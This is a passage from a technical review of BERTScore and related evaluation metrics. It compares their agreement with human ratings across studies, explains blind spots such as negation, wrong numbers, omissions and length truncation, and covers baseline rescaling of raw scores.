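*BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It gathered 11 sets of human ratings from seven kinds of task and computed the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and ratings of correctness. BERTScore F1 had the highest correlation of the four metrics below on only three of the 11 sets. The table shows those three first, then five of the others.

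| Dataset and task | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2019, translation | 0.155 | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.205 |
| ASSET, text simplification | 0.476 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.734 |
| Summaries in eight languages | 0.480 | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.628 |
| Flickr8k, image captions | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.565 | 0.474 |
| REALSumm, summaries | 0.376 | 0.474 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
| SummEval, summaries | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.131 |
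| EfficientQA, factual questions | 0.108 | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| OK-VQA, questions about images | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.051 | 0.099 |

The plain average over all 11 sets is 0.42 for BLEURT, 0.41 for both METEOR and ROUGE-1, 0.39 for BERTScore F1 and 0.35 for BLEU. The paper's own averages are much lower, between 0.12 and 0.14, and are not the means of its columns, but they put the metrics in the same order. BLEU is clearly the weakest, and the other four are close.

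The EfficientQA result is the most relevant to open-ended answers, and there ROUGE-1 agreed with human judges much more closely than BERTScore did. The judges had marked 9,000 answers that five systems gave to 1,800 factual questions. Answers to such questions are usually a name, a date or a short phrase. A plausible explanation, which Scialom and Hill did not test, is that BERTScore gives partial credit when a model names the wrong city, because city names tend to have similar vectors, while ROUGE-1 is correctly 0. Scialom and Hill point to the number of possible right answers and the general knowledge needed to judge them. They find that all metrics do worse as these increase, with BERTScore, BLEURT and a similar learned metric declining most.

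In the newer *BenGER* study, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write solutions to German law exams. On 15 model-written solutions that human examiners had graded without knowing who wrote them, the Pearson correlation with the grades was 0.59 for BERTScore, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.70 for BLEU. Fifteen texts are very few, but BERTScore also had the lowest correlation on almost 7,000 solutions to published exams graded by an LLM judge, with 0.37 against 0.42 for BLEU and 0.52 for ROUGE.

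The paper attributes this to the way German law students write. A solution states the legal rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and concludes, citing statutes by section number. Good solutions therefore share a lot of exact wording. Length may be another cause. The average solution ranged from about 700 to 2,800 words depending on the model, well beyond the 512-token limit of the standard BERTScore program. If the team used that program without splitting the texts, BERTScore covered only the opening of most solutions.

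The order of the metrics changed again for whole models. On the published exams, BERTScore's ranking of the 12 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the LLM judge's, the highest of any metric.

Results like these make the original claims for each metric hard to rely on. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the original validation studies of the common metrics. Most reported a good correlation with human judgement, but each used its own task and dataset, and often a different correlation coefficient. BLEU's evidence, for example, came from system-level comparisons of translations between Chinese and English. None of these studies shows how a metric would perform under another metric's conditions.

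Later studies often contradicted the first ones and each other. Oliva and colleagues describe one dispute over which ROUGE variant to use. In 2013, Rankel and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 was the weakest variant on news summaries and ROUGE-4 the strongest. Four years later, Peyrard and colleagues found ROUGE-1 the best on a different dataset. BERTScore's lead therefore depends on which variant it is compared with. On MORQA's Chinese skin questions, BERTScore is 0.27 ahead of ROUGE-L but only 0.01 ahead of ROUGE-2.

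### When the better-scoring text is the worse one

A metric can correlate with human ratings and still consistently favor one kind of text. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found such a bias in the scoring of notes that emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to a hospital ward. Three emergency physicians and an informatics specialist spent 200 hours correcting existing notes from a New York hospital. The team trained a version of the small model Llama 2 on 1,500 of the corrected notes and kept 100 for testing. They then scored the model's notes and the doctors' original notes against the corrected ones, and the three physicians rated both kinds of note for 50 patients.

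| Measure | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.876 | 0.827 |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Readability (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Patient safety (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

All the similarity scores favored the model's notes, but all the physicians' ratings favored the doctors' notes. BERTScore therefore ranked the two in the wrong order, as ROUGE did. The most likely reason is that the model had learned the style and format of the corrected reference notes, which the doctors had not seen when they wrote theirs. The raters were the same physicians who had corrected the reference notes, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from a difference in taste.

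The difference also had clinical consequences. The physicians rated safety on a scale where 1 is life-threatening, and in 11 of 150 ratings they gave the faulty logic in a model's note a 2, the second most serious level. No doctor's note scored 2 or lower for its logic.

MORQA shows a milder version of the same effect. For the wound questions, Yim and colleagues scored one doctor's reference answer against the other two, and GPT-4o's answer against all three. In English, the average BERTScore was 0.663 for the doctors and 0.664 for GPT-4o. In Chinese, ROUGE-L was 0.23 for the doctors and 0.50 for GPT-4o. Doctors accepted 97.5% of one another's answers, but GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.86 out of 1 with the English raters and 0.66 with the Chinese one. The comparison favors GPT-4o somewhat, because a third reference gives its answers another chance to match. Even so, the nearly identical BERTScores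 in English don't reflect a difference in quality that was clear to the raters.

### Why the size of the gap varies

BERTScore's advantage over BLEU and ROUGE shrinks with more references, because BLEU and ROUGE then have more wordings to match. *BEAMetrics* computed each metric's correlation with human ratings once with a single reference and once with all of them. On the caption dataset PASCAL-50S, BERTScore F1 scored 0.439 to BLEU's 0.295 with one reference, and 0.526 to 0.503 with all of them. On Flickr8k, BERTScore F1 was 0.013 ahead of BLEU with one reference and 0.046 behind with all of them. Most question-answering datasets have one or two references per question, which favors BERTScore.

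ROUGE's correlation fell to near 0 on closely matched systems, and the same happens to any metric when the answers differ little in quality. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of *σ*, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

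The correlation is 0.89 when *σ* = 2, 0.45 when *σ* = 0.5, and 0.10 when *σ* = 0.1, although the metric is equally accurate in all three cases. When two metrics' correlations shrink, the difference between their correlations shrinks too.

*The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) tested four strong models on 50 questions in Portuguese about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change. Spearman correlations with human ratings of correctness were 0.05 for ROUGE-1, −0.04 for BLEU and 0.03 for BERTScore F1. The paper concludes that the metrics can't predict the quality of such answers. But the four models' average correctness ratings all lay between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5, and the raters agreed with each other only slightly to moderately. These conditions probably explain much of the result, since they would have made even a good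 metric look poor. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached a correlation of only 0.15. The result does show that BERTScore can't rank strong models whose answers are nearly equal in quality, and people comparing current models often want such a ranking.

Metrics look better on older systems because those systems differ more in quality. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Novikova and colleagues in which automatic metrics could identify poor outputs but had trouble telling medium ones from good ones.

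BERTScore's advantage over BLEU and ROUGE depends on answer length. It won most reliably on single sentences, such as the WMT translations. It won less reliably on the very short answers in EfficientQA, which gave the encoder almost no context, and on German exam solutions that ran to many pages. Yim and colleagues suggest that BERTScore did well on the Chinese skin and MedDialog answers because those answers were shorter. LiveQA is an exception, since its answers are often a paragraph long and BERTScore did well on them.

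BERTScore's lead over BLEU varies by language, partly because exact matching penalizes differences in word endings. On the 2018 translations out of English, its lead in segment-level *τ* was 0.19 for Finnish, which has a great many endings, and 0.05 for Chinese, which has almost none. But the lead was only 0.09 for Russian, which also has many endings, so endings don't fully explain the variation.

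Chinese is written without spaces, so scores also depend on how the text is split. *MORQA* split it into single characters. Many Chinese words have two characters, so ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs, comes close to counting whole words. That is probably why ROUGE-2 nearly matched BERTScore on the Chinese skin questions but was far behind in English.

Which metric agrees better with human raters can depend on what the raters were asked to judge. For the SummEval summaries in *BEAMetrics*, experts rated the same texts on several qualities. ROUGE-1 agreed better with the experts than BERTScore F1 did on correctness (0.167 against 0.131), but BERTScore agreed better on coherence (0.347 against 0.181). In *MORQA*, the English-speaking doctors rated overall quality, while the Chinese rater judged consistency with the references, which is closer to what a similarity metric measures. This may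 have helped BERTScore on two of the three Chinese sets, but not on the wounds set.

Raters can also reward things that the references lack. In the Portuguese study, the instructions asked for one short sentence. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 often wrote more, and raters gave it the highest ratings for correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. GPT-4o stayed closer to the short references and had the best ROUGE and BERTScore F1, but its completeness rating was the lowest, at 3.95 against Sabiá-3's 4.70.

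Disagreement among raters also limits how closely a metric can match them here. In the PET study, a second physician scored 20 of the cases, and the two physicians' scores had a correlation of 0.654. The best adapted metric's correlation of 0.568 looks modest but is fairly close to that level. Tie and colleagues also asked three physicians to rate conclusions that human doctors had written. The physicians rated the usefulness of their own conclusions at 4.75 out of 5 on average and that of their colleagues' conclusions at 4.03, marking the latter down mainly for clarity and unnecessary additions. A reference written by one doctor reflects that doctor's habits as well as the facts, and a similarity score rewards matching both.

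## Which errors does BERTScore fail to notice?

BERTScore tends to miss errors that change only a few words, such as an added "not", a wrong dose or two swapped names. It also lowers the score only slightly when an answer leaves out whole sections or adds false statements on the right topic. BLEU and ROUGE barely penalize a single wrong word either, and BERTScore usually beats them in direct tests.

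### Why one wrong word costs so little

BERTScore averages over tokens, so each token has only a small share of the result. Suppose a 20-token answer copies the reference except for one wrong number. If the other 19 tokens match at 1 and the wrong number's closest match has a similarity of 0.85, precision is

$$P = \frac{19 \cdot 1 + 0.85}{20} = 0.9925$$

The error lowers precision by 0.0075. In general, one wrong token with a best similarity of *s* lowers the precision of an *n*-token answer by (1 − *s*)/*n*, so the same error in a 200-token answer lowers it by less than 0.001. This calculation ignores the other 19 tokens, whose vectors also shift when the number changes. But even if their similarities all fell to 0.99, precision would still be 0.983.

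BERTScore can give contradictory sentences a high similarity score, as with "the test was positive" and "the test was negative", because words that fit the same contexts get similar vectors even when their meanings conflict. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT has a limited ability to recognize opposites, represents numbers imprecisely and handles names unreliably.

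A harmless rewording can lower the score more than an error does. If a correct 20-token answer replaces two words with synonyms that match at 0.90 each, its precision is 0.99, slightly below that of the answer with the wrong number. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) broke down the scores of several BERT-based metrics by linguistic factor and found that all of them depend substantially on word overlap, as BLEU and ROUGE do.

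Idf weighting helps with some of these errors. If the wrong number is rare and gets three times the weight of an average token, the score penalty rises from 0.0075 to about 0.02. But "not" is common and gets a low weight, so idf weighting makes a negation even harder to detect.

### Negation and opposites

BERTScore can give a high score to an answer that contradicts the reference. If the reference is "the drug is safe during pregnancy" and the answer is "the drug is not safe during pregnancy", every word of the reference also appears in the answer, so recall is 1, ignoring any effect of context on the embeddings. Only the added "not" lowers precision. If its best match has a similarity of 0.60, precision is 6.6/7 = 0.94 and F1 is 0.97.

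The evidence suggests that "not" usually doesn't change the vectors of the words around it enough to lower the score further. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several tests. In 2020, Allyson Ettinger had BERT complete sentences that say what category something belongs to. When she added "not", BERT still predicted the category the thing belongs to, which made the sentence false. In 2022, Leung and colleagues scored 20 sentence pairs with BERTScore and similar metrics, and negated sentences still got high similarity scores. The same year, Koch and colleagues damaged sentences step by step. Scores fell for other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negation.

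*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics by negating a growing share of the sentences in human-written texts. BERTScore passed, but a metric passes if its score falls as more sentences are negated, however small the fall. BERTScore can therefore pass and still give a negated answer a high score.

BERTScore also has trouble noticing when a word is replaced with its opposite. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) examined translations of texts that express feelings or opinions and concluded that BERTScore doesn't adequately capture such a swap, although it easily recognized nonsense. Among translations from Arabic and Spanish, those with a critical error in sentiment averaged only 8 points lower on BERTScore than those without one. The gap for METEOR was 7 points.

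Training on negated sentences can fix part of the problem. Anschütz and colleagues built a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half paraphrased, and retrained two models on it. One was a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a single vector. The table shows how sensitive the scores were to errors in DEMETR, a benchmark of translations with deliberate errors. Higher numbers mean greater sensitivity, and the last row shows the sensitivity to a completely unrelated translation for comparison. BERTScore wasn't included.

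| Error | BLEURT | Embedding model | Embedding model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Opposite word | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Learning to detect one kind of error doesn't automatically make a metric detect others. Retraining made the embedding model much more sensitive to negation, but the model still hardly reacted to wrong numbers and became less sensitive to wrong names. Its average score on a standard set of search tasks also fell from 43.1 to 36.1.

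### Numbers, dates and names

BERTScore missed several factual errors in the 560 German-to-English translations that Zhang and colleagues ranked by similarity to the reference translations.

| Reference | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … lack of knowledge of the German language | … lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| On Monday night Hungary closed its … border | Hungary had in the night of Tuesday closed its … border | 413 | 135 | 55 |
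| They got nothing, but … | You got nothing, but … | 428 | 174 | 318 |

Human raters ranked the translation with the wrong language third from last, while BERTScore ranked it in the top quarter. BLEU ranked that translation more accurately, but it overrated the one with the wrong day even more than BERTScore did. These are again hand-picked disagreements, so they don't show how often BERTScore misses such errors.

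BERTScore confuses words such as the names of languages or weekdays, because they can fill the same place in a sentence. It should confuse doses just as easily, because "5 mg" and "50 mg" occur in the same kinds of instructions.

### Wrong answers that resemble the reference

Hanna and Bojar measured how often BERTScore gives a correct translation a higher score than an incorrect one. They began with TQ-AutoTest, a small set of German sentences that each contain a particular difficulty for translators. They used one correct translation as the reference and checked whether BERTScore scored another correct translation above one or two incorrect ones.

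BERTScore succeeded on 75.5% of the examples and BLEU on 36.2%. BLEU did no better than chance, since 71% of the examples had two incorrect translations to beat and random guessing would succeed about 38% of the time. BERTScore was right on every example where the error came from an ambiguous word, but on only 43% of those about function words, which are small grammatical words such as "or" and "of". One such error translates a sentence that means "You're crazy, aren't you?" as "You're crazy, or?" Some categories had only a handful of examples, so their percentages are rough.

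Their other translation test used machine translations with known errors. Each came with a corrected version, in which a person had fixed the machine's text, and a separate translation that a person had written from scratch. Hanna and Bojar used these in two ways:

- **Separate translation as the reference:** BERTScore had to score the corrected version above the faulty machine text. Both were worded differently from the reference.
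- **Corrected version as the reference:** BERTScore had to score the separate translation above the faulty machine text. The faulty text now shared most of its wording with the reference, and the correct one did not.

The table gives the share of examples that BERTScore got right, where chance is 50%.

| Error in the machine translation | Separate translation as reference | Corrected version as reference |
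|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 98% | 46% |
| Missing word | 97% | 46% |
| Wrong word order | 97% | 44% |
| Wrong ending | 100% | 50% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 73% |

BERTScore was almost perfect when the wording favored neither candidate. When the wrong text resembled the reference, it did no better than chance on any type of error except untranslated words. BLEU was right less than half the time in the easier setting and less than 13% of the time in the harder one.

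The harder setting resembles a common situation in grading language models, in which one model copies a phrase from the source document and gets a detail wrong, while another answers correctly in its own words. The stroke answer that shared five words with the heart attack reference is an example.

BERTScore detects errors more easily when they change several content words. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the reference says that a man's dignity had been violated, but the translation tells the reader to look at the dignity of an injured man. BERTScore ranked the translation 470th of 560, close to its human rank of 500th. BLEU ranked it 115th because the two sentences share a long phrase.

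### Swapped roles

An answer can use all the right words and still reverse who did what. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 is 1. BERTScore's greedy matching also ignores position, so it can match each token to the same token in the other text. The score can fall below 1 only because the encoder gives "Florida" a slightly different vector after "from" than after "to".

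Zhang and colleagues tested this with PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words, where only some pairs have the same meaning. For comparison, they used ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled as duplicates or not. They scored each pair and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

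| Metric or model | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| CharacTER (character edits) | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F1 with idf | 0.777 | 0.693 |
| BERT trained on ordinary pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT trained on both kinds | – | 0.831 |

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L fell almost to chance on the swapped pairs. BERTScore F1 did better, but with an AUC of 0.685 it still ranked a non-paraphrase above a true paraphrase about 3 times in 10. It was only 0.035 ahead of CharacTER, which uses no language model and counts the character edits needed to turn one text into the other.

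The last two rows come from classifiers, models trained to label pairs as paraphrases or not. BERT trained only on ordinary pairs did worse than chance on PAWS because it tended to label pairs with shared words as paraphrases. After training on swapped pairs as well, it reached 0.831. BERT can therefore learn to tell who did what to whom, but BERTScore uses BERT's vectors without this training.

### Missing content

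A single missing word can change the meaning of a sentence without lowering precision much. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference says that a car "was still running in the driveway", and the translation leaves out "running". Human raters ranked the translation 299th, while BERTScore ranked it 49th.

BERTScore's recall should fall when an answer leaves something out, but a rise in precision can hide the loss. He et al. cut words from the end of human-written news summaries and compared the rest with ten other human summaries of the same article. As they cut more, precision rose enough to offset the fall in recall, so F1 didn't go down. They suspect this happened because summaries of the same article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed this test too. On single translated sentences, which were already very close to their references,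 every metric detected the cuts.

*Sci2Pol*, the benchmark for policy briefs, tested far larger deletions. Wu and colleagues took a small Llama model's brief about central banks and climate risk, deleted its sections one at a time from the end, and scored what remained after each deletion against the expert's brief.

| What remained | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full brief | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
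| Without policy implications | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Without implications and methods | 0.883 | 0.855 | 0.869 |
| Title and policy problem only | 0.883 | 0.817 | 0.849 |
| Title only | 0.874 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

BERTScore F1 was slightly higher with two of the brief's four sections deleted than for the full brief. When only the title was left, F1 had fallen by 0.038. Recall for the title alone was 0.784, which is the average similarity between each token in the expert's brief and its closest match in the title. Recall rose slightly after the first deletion, which must be because the encoder gave the remaining tokens new vectors. With fixed vectors, deleting tokens can't raise recall.

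He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. The usual formula for that is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where β = 2 favors recall. This wouldn't have solved the problem here. F₂ is 0.862 for the full brief, 0.861 without the implications and methods, and 0.800 for the title alone. Recall on its own fell by only 0.005 when those two sections were missing. The test covers a single brief, so the exact numbers could differ for others, but a metric that hardly changes when half the sections disappear can't be used to check whether a brief is complete.

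### False statements on the right topic

Adding a false sentence to an answer lowers its precision only a little. Suppose a 100-token answer has a precision of 0.90, and the model adds a false 15-token sentence whose tokens match the reference with an average similarity of 0.80. Precision falls to (90 + 12)/115 = 0.887. A true sentence with the same similarities would lower precision by the same amount, because BERTScore compares the answer only with the reference, not with the facts.

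In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a master's thesis posted online in 2023, Ambsdorf (2022) gives an example with explanations of images. He retrained a model from the *e-ViL* benchmark that uses one part to answer a question about an image and another to write the explanation. He then withheld different inputs from the second part.

| Input for the explanation | e-SNLI-VE, METEOR | e-SNLI-VE, BERTScore | VQA-X, METEOR | VQA-X, BERTScore |
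|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features, question and answer | 19.24 | 81.56 | 20.56 | 86.37 |
| Question and answer only | 19.15 | 81.19 | 21.63 | 86.61 |
| Answer only | 8.75 | 75.02 | 17.97 | 83.43 |

Explanations written without any information from the image scored almost the same as those written with it, and slightly higher on VQA-X, though some were false or contained made-up details. In one example, the model had to explain why a photograph of a person on a horse contradicts the statement that someone is ordering an omelette at a diner. The full model wrote that a person can't ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The model without image features wrote that a person can't be "at a diner and at a restaurant" at the same time.

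Ambsdorf judged these explanations to be ungrounded by reading examples himself and had no human ratings, so the share of false explanations is unknown. The scores can't separate an explanation based on the image from one invented to fit the answer.

The contrast is even sharper in the bottom row. An explanation model given only the answer, which wrote things like "A man is a person", lost more than half of its METEOR score on e-SNLI-VE but only 8% of its BERTScore. This is partly because BERTScores fall in a narrow range.

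Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* that models writing medical reports can also invent clinically plausible findings, which surface-level language metrics may miss. Four of the 13 studies they audited included an evaluation by human experts.

As with ROUGE, making an answer longer can raise its BERTScore recall. In tests by He and colleagues, an unchanged copy of the source text could score at least as high on recall as a human-written text.

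### Text beyond the length limit

The standard program cuts off text after 512 tokens, which is roughly 400 English words, or fewer in text full of technical terms. It misses any errors after that point, and it can also lower the scores of correct answers. Suppose a short reference states the diagnosis in its first sentence, but a model spends 500 words on the symptoms before giving the same diagnosis. The program never compares the two diagnoses, and recall falls as if the model had left the diagnosis out.

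The limit may have contributed to *Sci2Pol*'s flat scores. The format Wu and colleagues describe adds up to roughly 450 words, or close to 600 tokens. The policy implications come last, so part of that section may not have been scored, in which case deleting it would have changed the scores little.

Splitting long texts into passages avoids truncation, but the user must then decide how to pair the answer's passages with the reference's. An encoder with a higher token limit makes this pairing unnecessary, though the user still has to choose a suitable layer.

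### Social bias

Encoders learn which words tend to occur together in ordinary text, including stereotyped pairings. If the reference is "the nurse finished the shift", the candidates "she finished the shift" and "he finished the shift" are equally good, because the reference doesn't specify a gender. BLEU and ROUGE give them equal scores. But if the encoder places "she" closer than "he" to "nurse", BERTScore ranks the stereotypical version higher.

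Tianxiang Sun and colleagues tested metrics for social bias in 2022 on six attributes, including race, gender, religion and age. They found significantly more bias in metrics based on language models, including BERTScore, than in traditional ones. They also cite research showing that some metrics are not robust to dialects, so a correct answer written in a dialect could lose points for its wording.

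Such biases are probably small for a single answer. They matter more when researchers average scores over thousands of answers about people, because a consistent preference doesn't cancel out as random errors do. They can also grow if developers use the score to choose or train a model, since following the stereotype more often raises a model's score.

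## What does a BERTScore of 0.86 tell a reader?

A BERTScore of 0.86 tells a reader very little by itself, because even unrelated text can score well above zero. A reader can interpret it only by comparing it with the score that unrelated text gets under the same settings. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer questions from Reddit. The models' average BERTScore F1 ranged from 0.853 to 0.866, while answers to different questions averaged 0.843.

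### A random floor for Reddit answers

The questions came from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions such as "What is the least stressful job?" People posted them in September 2025, at least nine months after the models' training data ended. The researchers prompted open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters to answer in fewer than 50 words. They dropped every question on which any model refused or mentioned being an AI, which left 11,528 questions.

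The references were the direct replies in each thread, with a median of 14 per question. For BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, the researchers used the score against the best-matching reply. For MoverScore and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, they averaged the scores over all the replies.

They then shuffled each model's answers so that every question was paired with the answer to a different question, and scored them again. The average score from this second run is the random floor. Shuffling doesn't change the answers' length or style, so any gap between the two runs must come from their content. The table gives both runs on a scale of 0 to 100.

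| Metric | Real answers, lowest to highest model | Mismatched answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 |
| BLEU-4 | 2.3 to 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 22.2 to 25.1 | 15.2 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 5.4 to 7.2 | 1.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 |
| BERTScore F1, raw | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8 | −6.7 |
| Sentence-embedding cosine (MPNet) | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 |

An answer to the wrong question gets about three quarters of a real answer's BLEU-1 score and about 98% of its raw BERTScore. MORQA counts BERTScores less than 0.05 apart as a tie, and by that rule real answers and answers to the wrong question would tie on average.

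### Why raw scores crowd together near the top

A Hugging Face forum post, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, reports the same problem with one pair of sentences, "who are you" and "look at the dogs". Their F1 was 0.875 with RoBERTa-large, the usual encoder for English.

The encoder is part of the cause. If its vectors pointed evenly in all directions, random pairs of words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found averages above 0 in almost every layer of three language models, and close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced these high averages to a few positions in the vectors, often one to three out of 768, that hold very large values for every token.

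For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Appending a 3 to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9, although they still differ completely in the first two positions. Identical vectors still have a cosine of 1, so the useful range has shrunk from 0–1 to 0.9–1.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average similarity of 0.71 between random tokens in layer 7 of the 12-layer RoBERTa, and one dimension of the vectors accounted for 73% of it. The highest average in any layer of BERT was 0.51. Older word embeddings, which ignore context, averaged 0.10 to 0.13.

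Greedy matching raises the score further because BERTScore keeps only the best match for each token. Suppose the similarities between unrelated tokens average 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The median Reddit reply is 17 words long, and the best of 17 such similarities would average about 0.84. The standard deviation is invented and real tokens aren't independent, but the example shows how unrelated texts can score that high.

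### Rescaling

Zhang and colleagues offer a correction called baseline rescaling. For each language and encoder, they paired up random sentences from a large crawl of the web, a million pairs in all, and averaged the BERTScores. This average is the baseline *b*, and the rescaled score is

$$\text{rescaled} = \frac{\text{raw} - b}{1 - b}$$

A typical random pair now gets about 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. The published scores in *RECOM* imply a *b* of about 0.817. Mistral-7B's raw F1 of 0.856 therefore becomes

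$$\frac{0.856 - 0.817}{1 - 0.817} = \frac{0.039}{0.183} = 0.21$$

The mismatched answers, at 0.843, become 0.14. Most of Mistral's 0.21 is therefore still random floor.

The floor is 0.14 rather than 0 because the researchers kept only the score for the best-matching reply, and an irrelevant answer will usually resemble at least one of 14 replies by chance. When they averaged over all the replies instead, the mismatched answers scored about 0 and the real ones between 0.03 and 0.08. The rescaled floor therefore depends on how many references there are and how the program combines them, and a standard baseline doesn't account for either.

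A baseline from random web sentences can also be too low for specialist text, where unrelated passages share a vocabulary. *BackTrend* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which AI research topics will grow, used BERTScore with RoBERTa-large and no rescaling to compare predicted topics with real ones. Unrelated phrases from the field scored above 0.85, and a wrong match could outrank the right one. The benchmark's main results use an LLM judge, and BERTScore appears only in an appendix.

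Rescaling makes scores easier to read but not more accurate. It never changes the order of two scores from the same encoder and layer, so system rankings and correlations with human ratings stay the same. With a *b* of 0.817, it multiplies every difference by about 5.5, including differences due to random error. A gap of 0.01 between two models becomes 0.055 but is no more reliable.

Rescaling also can't correct differences caused by the oversized positions, because those positions do more than add a constant. In the last layer of the smaller RoBERTa, the cosine computed without the three largest positions accounted for only 30% of the variation in the original cosine. Standardizing every position (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) before taking the cosine brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity, but the standard BERTScore formula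 doesn't include this step. The distortion is smaller in earlier layers, which may be one reason BERTScore works better with middle layers than with the last ones.

### Telling real answers from mismatched ones, and one model from another

Krishnappa and colleagues apply two tests to each metric. The first is whether it scores real answers above mismatched ones, which they call validity. The second is whether it separates one model from another, which they call discriminative power. With 11,528 questions even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they report its size as Cohen's *d*:

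$$d = \frac{\text{difference between the two averages}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

To compare two models, the researchers take the difference between their scores on each question and divide the average difference by the standard deviation of those differences. The result is an effect size, *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.63 means that one model outscores the other on about 74% of the questions, and a *d* of 0.09 means about 54%, where 50% would be an even split.

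The cosine of sentence embeddings was best at telling real answers from mismatched ones, with a *d* of about 2, but it barely separated the models. With the MPNet encoder, the *d* between any two models was at most 0.1, and their averages differed by only 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. BERTScore precision was worse at telling real answers from mismatched ones, with a *d* of about 0.8, but it seemed to separate the models best, with a *d* of up to 0.63.

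BLEU and ROUGE came out in the middle. Every model's real answers got higher average scores than its mismatched ones, but the largest *d* between two models was below 0.14 for BLEU-1 and 0.40 for ROUGE-L. Falcon3-10B scored highest on BLEU-1 and all three ROUGE metrics, but Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on BLEU-4.

Krishnappa and colleagues suspect that the same training makes sentence embeddings do well on the first test and badly on the second. MPNet's developers trained it contrastively, pulling the vectors of related texts together and pushing those of unrelated texts apart. Five answers to the same question are all on topic, so their vectors end up close together.

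*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) gives some support for the first half of this explanation. Among 19 encoders, nearly all the contrastively trained ones spread their vectors widely, while plain language models such as RoBERTa mostly crowded them into a few directions. When vectors are crowded together, even unrelated sentences look similar. Neither study compared the same encoder with and without contrastive training on the Reddit answers, so the second half is still a hypothesis.

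### How much of the difference between models is answer length?

BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly by answer length, shortest first. The table also gives each model's random floor, which is the score of its shuffled answers.

| Model | Words per answer | Raw precision | Rescaled F1 | Rescaled F1, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 0.867 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 0.864 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
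| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 0.852 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 0.848 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 0.848 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Every token in a short answer such as "I was on Facebook." can easily have a close match in one of the replies, while a 33-word answer contains more details that no single reply mentions.

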